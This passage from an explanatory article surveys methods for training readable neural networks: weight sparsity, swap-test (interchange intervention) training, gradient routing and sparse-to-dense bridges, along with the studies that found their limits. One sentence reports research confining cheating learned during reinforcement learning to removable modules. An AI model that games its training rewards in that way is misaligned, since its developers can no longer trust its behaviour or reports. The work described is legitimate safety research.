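When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits became smaller but it predicted Python less well. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest K2-Horizon model has thousands of times as many. Barez and colleagues still list keeping larger models readable as an unsolved problem in their 2026 survey. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this type ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they rule out training the most capable models this way.

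Limiting the number of active neurons may take less computation. Using 35 small models that write children's stories, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that a layer with 8 active neurons has to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. Nobody knows whether this holds for models with broader abilities.

### When the readable circuit is not the one in use

A small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the method that extracts them. One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori replaced it with a nonsense version in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet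 the method found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task.

This can happen because switching off components is itself a kind of training on outputs. The search keeps any combination of components that gives the right answers, even if those components never work together in the full model. Drori found a component that was negative for women's names in the extracted circuit but positive for men's names in the full model.

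The extracted circuits could also behave differently from the model on new sentences. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The sentences Drori used for the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong, evidently because they relied on the second name.

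Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training. Drori also set the excluded components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 components even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance, and their prediction about long lists held in the full model, so the evidence for the bracket circuit does not rest on its size alone.

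### Rewarding a network for passing swap tests

A trainer can choose an algorithm and train a network to respond as that algorithm would when parts of the network's internal state are swapped. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this *interchange intervention training* in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The trainer first chooses which activations stand for each step of the algorithm. The program then replaces those activations with the ones from another input, makes the matching replacement in the algorithm, and trains the network to give the algorithm's answer. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the total loss as the ordinary error plus λ times the error on these swaps.

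Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that reports whether two inputs, a and b, are both on. It has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
- h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. With both inputs on, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05. With only a on, it is 0.5; with only b on, it is 0.55; and with neither on, it is 0. All four outputs are correct.

In the chosen algorithm, h₁ stands for a and h₂ stands for b, and the answer is yes if both are on. To test whether the network works this way, we run it with only b on, but replace h₁ with its value from a run with only a on. The algorithm's answer is now yes, because both h₁ and h₂ are on. The network's units add up to only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, so it answers no. When both inputs are on in a normal run, the sum exceeds 1 only because each unit also responds slightly to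 the other input. The network matches the algorithm on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%.

No input produces this pair of hidden values, so testing outputs alone could not have exposed the failure. But the swap produces an error that gradient descent can correct. After one training step on the swap, the weights of 0.45 and 0.5 rise to about 0.50 and 0.55, the weights on h₁ and h₂ rise slightly, and the threshold falls from 1 to about 0.95. The same swap now gives a total of about 1.08, and the network gets all 32 right. Its answers on the four ordinary inputs haven't changed.

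The algorithm doesn't have to describe the whole task. In one of their larger tests, Geiger and colleagues used a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. They specified this rule but left the network to learn to recognise handwriting. On this task and two language tasks, networks trained with their method matched the chosen algorithms more closely and generalised better than those trained with the alternatives they tried.

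*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, however, that the swap test requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they study the model, and works only for tasks they can specify completely. That excludes tasks such as summarising a novel or judging whether an argument is sound, because nobody can write down the steps.

For this reason, researchers now often use the method to make test material. *InterpBench* (2024) describes 86 small transformers with known circuits, one of them based on a simplified version of the two-name circuit. Its stricter form of training also penalises the network if swapping parts outside the chosen circuit changes the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same approach to build networks that do one task by different mechanisms. The method doesn't always work, even for small programs.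 *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried it on 30 more programs but had to discard 21 because the trained transformers didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

Passing every swap doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm, either. As in Makelov and colleagues' example, a swap can succeed by mixing an activation the network ignores with one that can change its output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that such a mixture can even make unrelated properties look linked. For instance, the subject's gender can appear to determine whether a model writes "is" or "are". They found such false features in ordinary pretrained models, for both grammar and two-digit addition.

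In those experiments, the method searched a trained network for a combination that passed the test. Fixing the units before training makes this mistake less likely. But the retrained network in Geiger and colleagues' example still has both weights of 0.05, so h₁ still carries some information about b. The network passes the test because that information is too weak to change any answer.

Other ways of supervising a network's internals can miss the computation altogether. *ORION* (2026) trained transformers to represent the exact state of a calculation at each step, which was expected to move the calculation into its own part of the activations. The correct state could be decoded, but removing the part that was supposed to carry the calculation did no more damage than removing a random part of the same size. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also acknowledges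 a general risk that using a reading of a network's internals as a training target can change the representation and spoil the reading.

### Assigning skills to places

In *Gradient routing*, the trainer blocks some of the corrections that backpropagation normally sends from every example to every weight, depending on what the example is about. The method doesn't change how outputs are scored or require the trainer to specify an algorithm for the network to learn.

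In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Corrections from the digits 0 to 4 could reach only the first 16 numbers, and corrections from 5 to 9 only the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers encouraged the halves to specialise. To check the result, the researchers trained a separate network to rebuild pictures from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same picture every time.

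Cloud and colleagues also confined the learning of the word "California" in a language model to a single activation in each of several layers. Those activations came to represent related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" too, even though the researchers had confined only "California". They call this *absorption*, and propose that once one part of a network has learned something useful for a topic, it reduces the error on related examples, so the other parts have less to learn from them.

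Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They trained separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module left a model much like one that had never trained on that subject. Absorption seemed to help when only half the training examples had labels. With the modules removed, the model did as well on their subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained without the labelled examples did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it still learned from the unlabelled ones. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used routing to confine cheating to removable parts in models of up to 32 billion weights.

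Gradient routing has therefore reached much larger models than sparse training has, but Roland and colleagues note that it doesn't constrain what the network learns inside each module. A developer may know that most of the virology is in one module and still not know how the model answers a question about viruses. Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few properties that matter for safety, such as hazardous knowledge, might be enough, so they don't aim for a full explanation.

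The boundaries are also imperfect. In an 800-million-weight model, Roland and colleagues let about half the batches of specialist text update the shared part of the network too, so some of the specialist knowledge could end up there. If two skills depend on the same knowledge, as vaccine research and weapons research partly do, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. The researchers haven't tested the method on the largest models or studied how later stages of training affect the separation.

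### From a small readable model to a large one

Training the most capable models to be readable costs too much, so Gao and colleagues hope that small sparse models will help explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's activation representing the type of quotation mark from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

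This is better evidence than a shared mistake, because two different mechanisms can fail on the same input. But the bridges were trained to make the two models work together, and the dense model had only four layers. The parts of a dense model and a sparse one also may not correspond one to one. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate their sparse layer, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons.

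Researchers also can't use a small model to study an ability it doesn't have. Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, or connecting a sparse model to a large one to study a narrow subject such as deception. They admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, forcing most of the weights to zero would produce either a worse model or a very large circuit.

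### Why nobody can do this with a brain

All these methods require researchers to train a network from scratch, calculate a correction for every connection, and block or change any of those corrections. Neuroscientists can't do any of this with a brain. They can choose what an animal experiences and when to reward it, but its nervous system adjusts its own connections, as it did in Skinner's pigeons.

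In 1969 Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food when a particular neuron in the motor cortex fired faster, and they learned to make it do so. He could reward the neuron's activity, but he could not choose which connections changed or make the rest of the brain solve the problem with as few connections as possible. Lappalainen and colleagues used the fly's wiring to constrain their model of the fly, but nobody can rewire the fly to match a simpler model. A neuroscientist who can't follow a circuit can record more of it or look for a simpler animal, but can't raise the same animal again with only one in every 1,000 of its connections.
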